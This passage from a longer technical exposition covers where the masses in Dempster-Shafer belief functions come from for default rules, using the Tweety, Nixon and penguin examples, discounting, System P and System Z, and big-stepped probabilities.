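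When neither class contains the other, there may be no good choice between them. Bacchus and colleagues imagine that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers develop heart disease, and that Fred is in both groups. Kyburg's system gives the range from 0 to 1 for Fred's chance of heart disease. They consider this too cautious, since Fred's doctor needs some guidance. But their own formula would give less than 2%, lower than for either group alone, if few people were in both groups. The formula treats 1/2 as neutral, so it counts both frequencies as evidence that Fred will stay healthy. If only 3% of the whole population develop heart disease, being in either group is instead evidence that he will develop it. Using these frequencies as masses in Dempster's rule has the same effect. An accurate frequency can therefore be the wrong mass to combine, because how far it supports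 a claim depends on how common the property is in general.

### Generic sentences and frequencies

"Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement without a word such as "all" or "most". People accept many generics that are false of most cases, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few mosquitoes do, and "ducks lay eggs", although males and ducklings do not. Conversely, "books are paperbacks" sounds wrong even if most books are. People's agreement with a generic is therefore a poor guide to its mass.

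This is a bigger problem for anyone who collects defaults from ordinary speech than for anyone who uses observed frequencies. People who accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" don't conclude that the mosquito on their arm carries it. The sentence fits Neufeld and Poole's reading, on which being a mosquito makes carrying malaria more likely. A mass near zero for the claim that a particular mosquito carries malaria would still be correct. People sleep under nets because the disease is serious, and raising the mass to 0.95 to justify the net would confuse how harmful an error would be with how probable it is.

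Some useful defaults have frequencies far from one for a similar reason. A doctor who must treat an infection before the test results arrive may assume the most common cause, even if it accounts for only 40% of cases. A mass of 0.4 describes the evidence correctly, and the doctor chooses the assumption by comparing the available treatments. Kyburg (1989), in *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, holds that when something serious depends on whether a bird can fly, even a vague idea of the proportion is more useful than knowing that birds "typically" fly. Kyburg also doubts that the frequency is high enough to make us practically certain that a random bird flies. Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1993), in *Statistical Foundations for Default Reasoning*, accept that some defaults, such as McCarthy's conventions, have little to do with statistics, but they treat the true proportion of flying birds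 as a guide to how reasonable "almost all birds fly" is.

Frequencies are harder to use when a default seems to describe what is normal but the normal case is rare, as when most birds in spring are nestlings. Kyburg suggests that we could replace typicality here with a hypothetical frequency, the proportion of birds that would fly under suitable conditions. But we then have to choose the conditions, which is the reference class problem again, and the resulting mass applies only to birds that meet them. If 99% of healthy adult birds fly, but only 40% of the birds in a spring wood are healthy adults and the others cannot fly, the frequency of flying for a bird we know only to be in that wood is about 0.4.

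## Can human judgement or the reliability of a source supply the masses?

Nobody has counted cases for most of the rules people use, so the masses for those rules have to come from judgement. In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer (1981) argues that we can judge the strength of evidence by comparing it with an imaginary case whose chances we know. A mass of 0.95 then means the evidence is about as strong as a message that has a 0.95 chance of being reliable.

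### Standard cases

In Shafer's general case, someone picks a code at random from a list, uses it to encode a true message and sends us the result. We know the list and the chance of each code, but not which one the sender picked. We decode the message with every code, and each one gives a statement of the form "the truth is in A". The mass of A is the total chance of the codes that give that statement. If codes with chances of 0.5 and 0.3 both give "Tweety is a bird", and a code with a chance of 0.2 gives "Tweety is a bird or a bat", the masses are 0.8 and 0.2.

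If a second message arrives and its sender chose a code independently of the first sender, Dempster's rule combines the two messages. It discards each pair of codes that decodes them into contradictory statements, because the senders cannot have used that pair.

In *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, Shafer and Tversky (1985) suggest that, for simple support functions, we compare the evidence to a machine with two modes. In one mode it announces only truths, and in the other we have no idea what it will announce. The chance that the machine is in its truthful mode becomes the mass of the announced claim, like the 0.9 for Betty's report of the fallen limb. A Bayesian would instead compare the evidence to a game of chance that determines whether the limb fell.

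Shafer and Tversky try the method on fossils from East Turkana in Kenya. The anthropologists Alan Walker and Richard Leakey had concluded that three types of early hominid were probably three species. Shafer and Tversky assign a mass of 0.75 to a single species, based on one theoretical argument. Based on the differences between the types, they assign 0.5 to three species and most of the rest to less specific claims. Based on where the fossils were found, they assign 0.99 to "three species, or one particular grouping into two". Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.50 in three species, whereas a Bayesian analysis of the same evidence gives 0.80. Almost all of the 0.50 comes from the mass of 0.5 for the differences between the types, so an expert who chose 0.7 there would get a belief of about 0.7.

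Shafer and Tversky acknowledge that there may be no repeated cases against which to test such numbers, and they treat the result as an argument that others can criticise. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, holds that belief functions, unlike sets of probabilities, have a simple and direct interpretation in terms of a person's state of belief. Shafer doubts that the person has a precise state of belief before working through the evidence. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he adds that the result depends on how the person constructs it. Two careful assessors could therefore reach different masses without either making a mistake.

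### A reliable source for "birds fly"

Suppose a field guide contains the rule "birds generally fly", and we treat the guide as a machine that has a 0.95 chance of being in its truthful mode. We could check this number by counting how many of the guide's other statements are correct. But even if the guide is right about birds, its rule allows exceptions, so it does not follow that Tweety flies. If we changed the rule to "all birds fly", a single flightless bird would show that the machine was not in its truthful mode. Conditioning would then move all the mass to Ω, and the rule would no longer support the conclusion that other birds fly.

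The machine therefore has to run separately for each bird. Each time we enter that something is a bird, the machine outputs "it flies", and on each run it has a 0.95 chance of being in its truthful mode. The mode plays the same role as Wilson's hidden condition.

The guide's own reliability is a separate matter, and Shafer and Tversky's two-stage machine can represent both. This machine makes two announcements and may slip into its untrustworthy mode before either one, after which it stays there. Let r₁ be the chance that the guide is wrong about birds, and r₂ the chance that a correct rule still fails to settle Tweety's case. The masses are

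(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) for "birds generally fly, and Tweety flies"

(1 − r₁)r₂ for "birds generally fly"

r₁ for Ω.

If r₁ is 0.02 and r₂ is 0.05, belief that Tweety flies is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931.

The guide's record can supply r₁, but r₂ is harder to find because it is not simply the proportion of birds that cannot fly. A machine in its untrustworthy mode may still happen to announce the truth. If it does so in a fraction q of those cases, and s = 1 − r₂ is the chance of the truthful mode, then

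proportion of birds that fly = s + (1 − s)q.

Suppose 95% of birds fly. Then s is 0.95 if q is 0, 0.9 if q is 0.5, and 0.5 if q is 0.9. We cannot observe q without knowing which mode the machine was in, so two people who counted the same birds could defend very different masses. Laskey (1989), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, likewise describes two examples that give identical belief functions but different Bayesian probabilities.

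The comparison also assumes that we learn nothing else that bears on which mode the machine is in. Shafer imagines a detective who traces a burglar to a rooming house and puts a mass of 0.95 on the burglar being one of its residents. If there are 20 residents and 19 of them have perfect alibis, the whole 0.95 moves to the last one. Shafer also works through the case assuming that chance determined who the burglar was, with a chance of at least 0.95 that it was a resident and equal chances for each resident. Given the alibis, the lower limit on the chance that the last resident is the burglar is then only 0.49.

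Shafer sees an advantage in not having to assume prior chances for the residents. But after 19 alibis the detective might reasonably doubt the trail to the house, just as we doubt that the bird rule applies to Tweety once we learn it is a penguin. A fixed reliability of 0.95 cannot reflect this doubt.

### Belief as the probability of a proof

Pearl interprets belief as a "probability of provability". He starts with several logical theories, each a set of axioms with its own probability. Belief in a claim is the total probability of the theories from which it follows. For Tweety, one theory contains the axiom "if Tweety is a bird, it flies" and has a probability of 0.95, and the other lacks this axiom and has a probability of 0.05. The belief of 0.95 is the probability that we have a proof that Tweety flies.

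Someone deciding whether Tweety's cage needs a top wants to know how likely Tweety is to fly, whether or not this can be proved. If s is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the belief that Tweety flies is 0.5, even though 95% of birds fly. Anyone who relied on the belief alone would badly underestimate the need for a top.

Pearl looked for practical problems in which Dempster's rule calculates what people want to know. The only example he found was the probability that the manager of a completed project had no choice but to make a certain decision. Diagnosing a circuit and scheduling a construction project do not qualify.

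Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, lists other cases where people care about justification. Courts aim to remove doubt, stock analysts must justify their recommendations to clients, and participants in a policy debate may never find out who was right. Masses suit a default reasoner whose task is to report which conclusions its rules support, but a reasoner that must act on those conclusions also needs probabilities.

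### Can bets reveal the masses?

Smets's theory has a separate step for decisions. As Denœux (2010), in *Theory of belief functions*, explains, people reason with masses and convert them into probabilities only when they have to act. The conversion divides each mass equally among the worlds in its set:

BetP(ω) = sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain ω,

where |A| is the number of worlds in A.

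In Denœux's example, Peter, John and Mary are suspects in a murder. A witness who is drunk 20% of the time saw a man leave, which puts a mass of 0.8 on "Peter or John". Other evidence puts 0.6 on the murderer being blond, as John and Mary are. Dempster's rule gives 0.48 to John, 0.32 to "Peter or John", 0.12 to "John or Mary" and 0.08 to Ω. The betting probability for John is therefore

0.48 + 0.32/2 + 0.12/2 + 0.08/3 ≈ 0.73.

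We can't work out someone's masses from their bets alone, because many mass functions lead to the same bets. If the bird rule puts 0.95 on "Tweety flies" and leaves 0.05 on Ω, the betting probability of flying is 0.975. Masses of 0.96 for flying, 0.01 against and 0.03 on Ω also give 0.975. With n worlds, we can choose n − 1 betting probabilities freely, but 2ⁿ − 2 masses. For the three suspects, that is two betting probabilities and six masses.

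The principle of least commitment would select the masses 0.95 and 0.05, because no other belief function that fits the bets puts more mass on Ω. This choice is right only if the person has no evidence against flying.

Bets on a different set of possibilities could in principle supply the missing information. Suppose we divide "does not fly" into "flightless but swims" and "neither flies nor swims". The 0.05 on Ω now covers three possibilities instead of two, so the betting probability of flying falls from 0.975 to about 0.967. If u is the uncommitted mass, the two probabilities differ by u/2 − u/3 = u/6, and multiplying this difference by six gives u = 0.05.

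Multiplying by six also magnifies errors. If one of the rates is wrong by 0.01, u is wrong by 0.06, which is more than the uncommitted mass itself. The method also requires a person to change their bet on flying just because someone has described flightless animals in more detail. If their bet stays the same, the calculation assigns them no uncommitted mass.

Bets do not show that someone's beliefs should form a belief function. A person who must accept either side of every bet can avoid a guaranteed loss only if their betting rates are ordinary probabilities. If they can choose which side to offer, the rates only have to be lower limits of some set of probabilities, and Shafer points out that not every set of lower limits is a belief function. He finds no betting scheme that singles out belief functions.

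Shafer and Tversky also doubt that imagining a bet helps people assess evidence, because it draws attention to the money and to what the opponent might know. They cite evidence that people will sometimes give up money to report what they believe.

### Asking people for masses

Another approach is to teach people what masses mean and ask for them directly. In *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, Curley and Golden (1994) trained participants and asked them to assess evidence in an invented legal case. According to Curley, nearly half consistently gave answers in the pattern the evidence should have produced, and the others consistently followed patterns of their own. Golden later improved the training and tested people twice. Their masses were fairly stable, though Curley thinks there was room for improvement. This stability shows consistency within each person over time,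 which is easier to achieve than agreement between people.

In Curley's experiment, participants read one to three pieces of evidence about seven suspects and divided their belief among sets of suspects. Curley compares mass on a set to a contingency reserve in a budget, which is money set aside for a general category but not yet divided among its items.

Some of the evidence pointed to different suspects. In Curley's illustration, one item puts 0.70 on suspect d and another puts 0.40 on suspect g. Dempster's rule combines these to give 0.58 to d, 0.17 to g and 0.25 to Ω. When evidence conflicted in this way, most participants kept supporting the suspects it pointed to, but a minority withdrew support and became undecided. Two people who agreed about each item separately could therefore disagree about the items combined.

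Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, asked 80 psychology students for conclusions instead of masses. The problems came from a list that the logician Vladimir Lifschitz had compiled to test non-monotonic logics. In one, electric drills are normally in a cabinet, but one of two drills is on the workbench, and the students had to say where the other was. The expected answer is "in the cabinet", because one exception should not affect a different object.

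Across four such problems, participants gave the expected answer 58.5% of the time. They answered "can't tell" 17.6% of the time and assumed that the other object resembled the exception 10% of the time. They gave the expected answer only 45% of the time when the problem described further similarities between the objects and stated where the exception was, but 76% of the time when it left out the similarities and stated only where the exception was not.

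One problem had two defaults, and each object was an exception to one of them. When participants answered for themselves, only 44% of their answers applied the other default to each object. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people expect an object that is unusual in one way to be unusual in others. If so, people partly accept the inheritance blocking that logicians regard as a fault.

In a pilot study using the Quaker and Republican rules, half the participants drew a conclusion about a Republican Quaker, and they split evenly between "pacifist" and "hawk". Under the ambiguity requirement, they should have drawn no conclusion. If a program's rules came from one of these people, its answer about Nixon could depend on which of them the programmer asked.

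Comparisons may be easier to make than numerical judgements. Shafer describes a proposal by the statistician I. J. Good in which judgements such as "A is more probable than B" restrict the acceptable probability functions. Shafer objects that we cannot make even these comparisons properly without knowing what kind of probability they refer to.

We could instead use comparisons to restrict belief functions, but they would not determine the numbers. The judgement that Tweety is more likely to fly than not requires only that belief in flying be greater than belief in not flying. To get a single function, we could require a difference of at least d and choose the least committed function that satisfies this, which puts mass d on "Tweety flies" and 1 − d on Ω. Two experts who made the same comparison would then get the same mass, but only because the method's designer had chosen d.

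Assessors can agree most closely when a source has a record. Two assessors can look up how often a witness was drunk or how many errors a field guide contains, and they should reach similar numbers. Such records help with testimony about Tweety, such as a report that it is a bird. They do not supply r₂, the number needed for a default, which is the chance that a correct rule fails to settle a particular case.

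### Revising masses after a conflict

In Shafer's approach, we judge a source's reliability without considering what it has reported. Cohen (2013) objects that people reasonably treat a conflict between sources as a sign that at least one is less reliable than they had thought. Cohen's system, the Non-Monotonic Probabilist, dates from the mid-1980s and treats masses as assumptions it can revise.

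Cohen adapts an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two analysts are trying to identify an object in an aerial photograph. Analyst A puts 0.99 on a field and 0.01 on a forest, and analyst B puts 0.99 on a building and 0.01 on a forest. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 that the object is a forest, which both analysts thought very unlikely. Shafer's remedy is discounting, which moves a fixed percentage of each analyst's mass to Ω because no analyst is perfectly reliable:

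| Discount for A | Discount for B | Field | Forest | Building | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 29% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

A difference of one percentage point between discounts makes a field twice as credible as a building when the discounts are small, but hardly matters when they are large. Shafer replies that we should have used larger discounts from the start, but Cohen points out that only the conflict gave us a reason to do so.

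Laskey and Cohen (2013), in *An Application of Non-Monotonic Probabilistic Reasoning to Air Force Threat Correlation*, set out what the system does when conflict exceeds a threshold:

1. It looks for a factor that would discredit one of the sources, and discounts that source if it finds one.
2. It may gather further independent evidence, which can help to show where the conflict comes from.
3. It may change the model behind one of the arguments.
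4. If the conflict remains, it discounts every source according to how much each contributes to the conflict.

Their prototype, which carries out the first and last steps, helps a pilot decide whether a newly detected missile site is a known one, a known one that has moved, or a new one. In their example, the conflict (the mass on contradictory combinations) was about 0.4, above the threshold of 0.25. The system tested for electronic interference and, based on the result, discounted one signal by 40%. This brought the conflict just below the threshold and raised the uncommitted belief from 0.24 to 0.31.

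The same procedure would help with Nixon. If the Quaker rule has a mass of 0.99 and the Republican rule 0.999, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.91 that he is not a pacifist. Suppose the system finds nothing to discredit either rule and discounts both by 30%. The beliefs become 0.40 that he is a pacifist and 0.42 that he is not. If another assessor had given the Quaker rule 0.999 and the Republican rule 0.99, the two beliefs would swap. Neither assessor would draw a conclusion about Nixon, even though they disagree about which rule is stronger.

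Discounting both rules would be a mistake in the penguin example. With masses of 0.9 for the bird rule and 0.95 for the penguin rule, a 30% discount lowers the belief that Tweety does not fly from 0.66 to 0.42. The system gets the right answer only if someone has listed being a penguin as a factor that discredits the bird rule, much as Smets and Hsia's user had to declare penguins atypical. Treating such a factor as absent until the system finds evidence of it is itself a default. Users also have to choose the threshold for conflict, and Cohen admits that the measures that guide the revisions are partly ad hoc.

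## Can masses infinitely close to zero and one replace exact numbers?

If nobody can justify choosing 0.99 over 0.999, we could accept only the conclusions that hold as the strength of every default approaches 1. The philosopher Ernest Adams developed this idea for conditional probabilities in a 1975 book, and Pearl later applied it to defaults. Benferhat and colleagues extended it to belief functions, hoping to avoid the question of where the numbers come from.

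### Defaults as limits

In Adams's semantics, a → b means that P(b | a) is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is positive and as small as we like. A set of defaults supports another default a → c if we can bring P(c | a) as close to 1 as we like by making ε small enough. *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* expresses this with a sequence of probability functions along which P(b | a) tends to 1 for every default a → b in the set.

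This handles the penguin example. As shown earlier, the probability that a penguin that is a bird flies is at most P(flies | penguin) / P(bird | penguin). The numerator now tends to 0 and the denominator to 1, so the penguin rule overrides the bird rule.

An epsilon-belief function applies the same idea to masses. Each of its masses is 0, e or 1 − e, where e is an infinitesimal, a quantity that we let tend to 0. Different sets may have different infinitesimals. The function satisfies a → b if bel(b | a) tends to 1 as all the infinitesimals tend to 0. By Dempster's conditioning,

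bel(b | a) = 1 − pl(a and not b) / pl(a).

Belief in b therefore tends to 1 exactly when the plausibility of "a and b" is infinitely larger than that of "a and not b". Here x is infinitely larger than y if y/x tends to 0. The next table compares e with two smaller quantities:

| e | e² | e² divided by e | e/100 | e/100 divided by e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
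| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

In the first row, e is only ten times as large as e², but the ratio e²/e shrinks toward zero as e does, so e is infinitely larger than e². It is not infinitely larger than e/100, because e is always 100 times as large as e/100.

The plausibility of a claim is at least that of its most plausible world and at most the sum of the plausibilities of all its worlds. Since there are finitely many worlds, the claim's plausibility has the same order as that of its most plausible world. To check the default "if a, then normally b", we only need to compare the most plausible world where a and b hold with the most plausible one where a holds and b fails.

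### The equivalence with System P

In the first system that Benferhat and colleagues define, a set of defaults supports a → b if every epsilon-belief function that satisfies the set also satisfies a → b. They prove that this gives exactly the conclusions of System P. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2004), in *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance*, list its rules:

| Rule | What it permits |
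|---|---|
| Reflexivity | a → a |
| Right weakening | From a → b, if b implies c, infer a → c |
| And | From a → b and a → c, infer a → (b and c) |
| Or | From a → c and b → c, infer (a or b) → c |
| Cautious monotony | From a → b and a → c, infer (a and b) → c |
| Cut | From a → b and (a and b) → c, infer a → c |

Cautious monotony gives the answer about Tweety in one step. Penguins are generally birds and generally do not fly, so something that is both a penguin and a bird generally does not fly. This inference uses the premise that penguins are birds, which had no effect when we combined the rules by Dempster's rule.

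Adams's infinitesimal probability functions are epsilon-belief functions that assign mass only to single worlds. Any default that holds in every suitable epsilon-belief function therefore also holds under Adams's semantics, which Lehmann and Magidor had shown to be equivalent to System P. So epsilon-belief functions support no defaults beyond those derivable in System P.

It remains to show that epsilon-belief functions support everything in System P. The rule "And", for example, infers a → (b and c) from a → b and a → c. An exception to the conclusion is a world where a holds but b or c fails. The plausibility of such exceptions is at most pl(a and not b) + pl(a and not c). The two premises make both terms negligible compared with pl(a), so their sum is negligible too. Benferhat and colleagues cover all the rules at once by showing that an epsilon-belief function satisfies a → b exactly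 when b holds in every preferred world of a. A preferred world of a is one where a holds and no other world where a holds is infinitely more plausible. Reasoning from preferred worlds was already known to obey System P.

### Red birds

System P cannot infer from "birds fly" that red birds fly, because a conclusion has to hold in every epsilon-belief function that satisfies "birds fly". One such function puts mass 1 − e on "a flying bird that is not red" and e on "a red bird that does not fly", so in it birds fly but red birds do not.

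In *On the Logic of Defaults* (1988), Geffner starts from similar rules and finds that they no longer support "Tweety flies" once we learn Tweety's colour. He adds a rule that keeps a conclusion unless the new fact contributes to an argument that the default does not apply. Being a penguin contributes to such an argument, but being red does not.

Geffner's first test for relevance blocked too many conclusions. For example, suppose that lawyers are generally rich, rich people generally own cars, and people in the city centre generally do not. Learning that a lawyer lives in the city centre would stop us from concluding that the lawyer is rich, because living there is an argument against owning a car and so, indirectly, against being rich. Geffner therefore disregards arguments that use two defaults with incompatible conclusions.

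### The least-commitment construction

Benferhat and colleagues instead narrow down the belief functions by the principle of least commitment, which Smets also used for conditional embedding. Formally, one function is less committed than another if it gives every claim at least as much plausibility. To build the least committed function for a set of defaults, they proceed as follows, where a world breaks a → b if a is true in it and b is false:

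1. Put nearly all the mass on the set of worlds that break no default, and leave an infinitesimal remainder on Ω.
2. Set aside the defaults that the resulting function satisfies.
3. Move nearly all the mass on Ω to the set of worlds that break none of the remaining defaults, and leave an infinitely smaller remainder on Ω.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the function satisfies every default.

The three penguin rules are "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". Every world with a penguin breaks at least one of them, so the first set, A₁, contains only flying birds and non-birds, none of them penguins. A₁ has mass 1 − e₁, and the remaining e₁ stays on Ω. This belief function satisfies "birds fly", because a flying bird has plausibility 1 and a flightless one has plausibility e₁. It does not satisfy the two penguin rules, because all penguins have plausibility e₁, whether or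 not they fly or are birds.

After setting "birds fly" aside, we form the set A₂ of worlds that break neither penguin rule. A₂ contains everything in A₁ as well as flightless birds, including flightless penguins that are birds. The final masses are

m(A₁) = 1 − e₁, m(A₂) = e₁ − e₂, and m(Ω) = e₂,

where e₁ is infinitely larger than e₂. Since the sets are nested, the plausibility of a world depends only on the smallest set that contains it:

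| Kind of animal | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| Flying bird or non-bird, not a penguin | 1 |
| Flightless bird, penguin or not | e₁ |
| Flying penguin, or penguin that is not a bird | e₂ |

If Tweety is a penguin and a bird, the belief that it does not fly is 1 − e₂/e₁, which tends to 1. The construction also works with ordinary numbers. If e₁ is 0.1 and e₂ is 0.005, the belief that a bird flies is 0.9 and the belief that a penguin does not fly is 0.95. These are the values Smets and Hsia wanted, and the nested sets produce them without anyone declaring that penguins are atypical birds. The infinitesimals only ensure that e₂ is small enough compared with e₁.

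No default mentions colour, so a red bird that flies has plausibility 1 and a red bird that does not has plausibility e₁. We therefore conclude that red birds fly. For Nixon, being a pacifist breaks the Republican rule and not being one breaks the Quaker rule. Both possibilities have plausibility e₁, so we conclude nothing. Entering the Quaker rule twice makes no difference, because it does not change which worlds break a rule. If someone enters both "birds fly" and "birds do not fly", the construction stops without a result, because no function can satisfy both.

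### The equivalence with System Z

Pearl's System Z reaches the same conclusions by sorting the defaults into layers. A set of defaults tolerates a → b if a and b are both true in some world that breaks none of the set's defaults. The first layer contains every default that the whole set tolerates. The next layer contains every remaining default that the remaining set tolerates, and so on until none are left. The rank of a world is the number of the highest layer in which it breaks a default, or 0 if it breaks none. System Z accepts a → b if the lowest-ranked world with a and b has a lower rank than every world with a and not b.

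In the first round of the least-commitment construction, "a and b" has plausibility 1 exactly when some world with a and b breaks no default, which is the definition of tolerance. Worlds with a and not b break a → b, so their plausibility is e₁. The defaults satisfied in this round therefore form the first layer of System Z, and each later round gives the next layer by the same reasoning. A world of rank 1 has plausibility e₁, a world of rank 2 has e₂, and so on. A lower rank means an infinitely higher plausibility, so the two methods agree on every conclusion. Benferhat and colleagues leave open whether tolerance or least commitment is the more natural starting point.

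System Z satisfies rational monotony in addition to the rules of System P. Under rational monotony, if a → c holds and a → not b does not hold, then (a and b) → c holds. Red birds therefore inherit flying, since the defaults do not support "birds are generally not red". Penguins do not inherit flying by this rule, because the defaults support "birds are generally not penguins".

Penguins do not inherit legs either. If we add "birds have legs", it joins "birds fly" in the first layer. A flightless penguin with legs breaks only "birds fly", while one without legs breaks both defaults. But both worlds are in A₂ and outside A₁, so both have plausibility e₁, and we can't conclude that penguins have legs. This problem, called inheritance blocking, arises because a world's plausibility depends on the highest layer in which it breaks a default, not on how many defaults it breaks there. Benferhat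 and colleagues solve it by giving each default its own infinitesimal and combining them by Dempster's rule.

### From infinitesimals to real masses

The least-commitment construction takes the order of e₁ and e₂ from the rules, which removes much of the arbitrariness. But Neufeld and Poole object that we generally can't find conditional probabilities infinitely close to 1 in a real domain. If 90% of birds fly, we need to know whether conclusions that hold in the limit also hold at 0.9.

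*Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* examines how System P's rules degrade when the probabilities are not infinitesimally close to 1. The next table gives the lowest probability that the conclusion can have when both premises have the stated probability:

| Rule | Both premises 0.9 | Both premises 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| And | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Or | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Cautious monotony | 0.89 | 0.99 |
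| Cut | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Neufeld and Horton's two classes, which shared their science students, are a worst case for the rule "Or".

A single step loses little if the premises are strong, but the losses accumulate. Suppose we have 69 defaults about birds, each with a mass of 0.99 and each based on distinct evidence. System P concludes that a bird generally has all 69 properties. Dempster's rule gives this a belief of

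0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998,

so it is slightly more likely than not that we lack support for at least one of them. In the limit there is no such problem, because (1 − e)⁶⁹ tends to 1 as e tends to 0. To keep the belief at 0.99 with real masses, each default would need a mass of about 0.99985, and with more defaults it would need to be higher still. A conclusion that is valid in the limit may therefore be unsafe at any particular strength if it depends on enough rules.

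The least-commitment construction hides this loss. It puts all 69 defaults in the first layer and gives a single mass of 1 − e₁ to the worlds that break none of them. If e₁ is 0.01, the belief that a bird has all 69 properties is 0.99. This is reasonable if the exceptions tend to occur together, for example because one rare condition causes them all, but not if they are independent.

With real masses, neither function is less committed than the other, so least commitment does not favour either. The plausibility that a bird lacks at least one of the properties is 0.01 under the nested function and about 0.50 under Dempster's rule. But the plausibility that it lacks exactly two particular properties is 0.01 under the nested function and 0.0001 under Dempster's rule. In the limit, the difference between 0.01 and 0.50 disappears, because both correspond to quantities of the same order as e₁.

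### Vanishing penguins and the lottery paradox

Letting the masses tend to 0 or 1 also has consequences for how common the exceptional classes can be. The probability that a bird is a penguin satisfies

P(penguin | bird) ≤ P(does not fly | bird) / P(does not fly | penguin and bird).

If 90% of birds fly and 95% of penguins do not, at most about 10.5% of birds are penguins. That conclusion is reasonable, but as both percentages approach 100%, the proportion of birds that are penguins tends to 0. Neufeld and Poole show that the probability that any animal is a penguin must then also tend to 0 (their example is the emu).

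The example of Ozzie's animal, which must be an emu, a kangaroo, a platypus or a dingo, illustrates the problem. Emus are exceptional because they do not fly, kangaroos because they are marsupials, and platypuses because they lay eggs. Dingos are not exceptional in any of these ways. The least-commitment construction gives the dingo plausibility 1 and the other three plausibility e₁, so we conclude that the animal is a dingo. The rules contain no information about how common these animals are or which of them Ozzie would choose. If someone added a rule to which dingos were an exception, the conclusion would disappear. Poole's own system can block such inferences with extra constraints, but whoever writes them has to know the right answers in advance.

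Neufeld and Poole describe this as a variant of the lottery paradox, which Kyburg published in 1961. In a lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe that it will lose. If we also believe whatever follows from our beliefs, we must believe that every ticket will lose, which contradicts our knowledge that one will win. Dubois and colleagues explain that raising the threshold for belief does not help, because a larger lottery brings the contradiction back.

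Epsilon-belief functions avoid the contradiction because the million tickets' plausibilities of winning must add up to at least 1, so they cannot all tend to 0. No epsilon-belief function can therefore satisfy "this ticket generally loses" for every ticket. But then a probability of 0.999999 is not enough to justify a default, and "birds fly" has a much lower probability than that.

### Big-stepped probabilities

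Another reply to the paradox uses only ordinary numbers. A probability function is big-stepped if each world is more probable than all the less probable worlds together. Dubois and colleagues give the example of five worlds with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. (The two least probable worlds may be equally probable.)

The same can be done for the penguin rules. Here is an invented population of 3,280 animals in which each group is larger than all the groups below it combined:

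| Kind of animal | Number |
|---|---|
| Flying bird, not a penguin | 2,187 |
| Flightless non-bird, not a penguin | 729 |
| Flying non-bird, not a penguin | 243 |
| Flightless bird, not a penguin | 81 |
| Flightless penguin that is a bird | 27 |
| Flying penguin that is a bird | 9 |
| Flightless penguin that is not a bird | 3 |
| Flying penguin that is not a bird | 1 |

The last two groups are there because "penguins are birds" is a default here, so it may have exceptions. In this population, 95% of birds fly, 90% of penguins are birds and 75% of penguins do not fly. If we accept a → b whenever P(b | a) is above 1/2, all three defaults hold, and so does the conclusion that a penguin that is a bird does not fly.

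Beliefs formed in this way never contradict each other. Among the worlds where a holds, the most probable one is more probable than all the others combined, so P(b | a) is above 1/2 exactly when b is true in that world. If P(b | a) and P(c | a) are both above 1/2, then b and c are both true in that world, so P(b and c | a) is above 1/2 too. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases*, use these functions, which Paul Snow had also studied, to give System P a semantics without infinitesimals.

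One big-stepped function is not enough for this, because it ranks almost every world above or below every other, so it would have to favour one answer about whether Nixon is a pacifist. We get the conclusions of System P by accepting only what holds in all the big-stepped functions that satisfy the defaults. We get those of System Z by considering all the functions that agree with its ranks, with ties broken in every possible way. Ordinary probabilities can therefore reproduce both systems.

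Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) show in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* how much of this structure is necessary if someone believes every claim whose probability reaches a fixed threshold between 1/2 and 1. If every world has a positive probability, some threshold makes these beliefs include all their logical consequences, and go beyond logical truths, exactly when at least one world has less probable worlds below it and is more probable than all of them combined. With four worlds of probability 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 both work. If the person's beliefs leave n worlds open, those worlds must have a total probability above n/(n + 1). Leaving 99 worlds open therefore requires being more than 99% certain that the actual world is among them.

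The 69 independent defaults do not meet this requirement. With 68 defaults at 0.99, the world where a bird has all the properties has a probability of about 0.505, more than all the other worlds together. With 69, its probability is 0.4998, so the claim that the bird has them all no longer reaches any threshold above 1/2. Big-stepped probabilities show that System P can be sound with ordinary numbers, but not that it is sound for every collection of strong rules.

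Dubois and colleagues respond to the lottery paradox by arguing that default reasoning is unsuitable for lotteries. All the tickets have the same chance, so no outcome is typical, and nobody is likely to have a consistent set of default rules about them. They suggest that where things follow regular patterns, we may be able to group the possibilities into meaningful classes with big-stepped probabilities. One method is to find the smallest set that is more probable than its complement, then repeat this within the complement. *A big-stepped probability approach for discovering default rules* uses such probabilities to extract defaults from a database of examples.

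Whether the probabilities are big-stepped depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we split the 2,187 flying birds into 100 equally common species, each species would have about 22 members. The largest group would be the 729 flightless non-birds, far fewer than the other 2,551 animals combined. The probabilities would no longer be big-stepped, even though the same proportion of birds would fly. To choose a suitable division, we need some idea of how common the classes are, so we still have to ask where the numbers come from. A rough idea may be enough. In the table, the flying birds would outnumber all the other animals combined as long as there were more than 1,093 of them.

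## How can the rules themselves fix the relative sizes of the masses?

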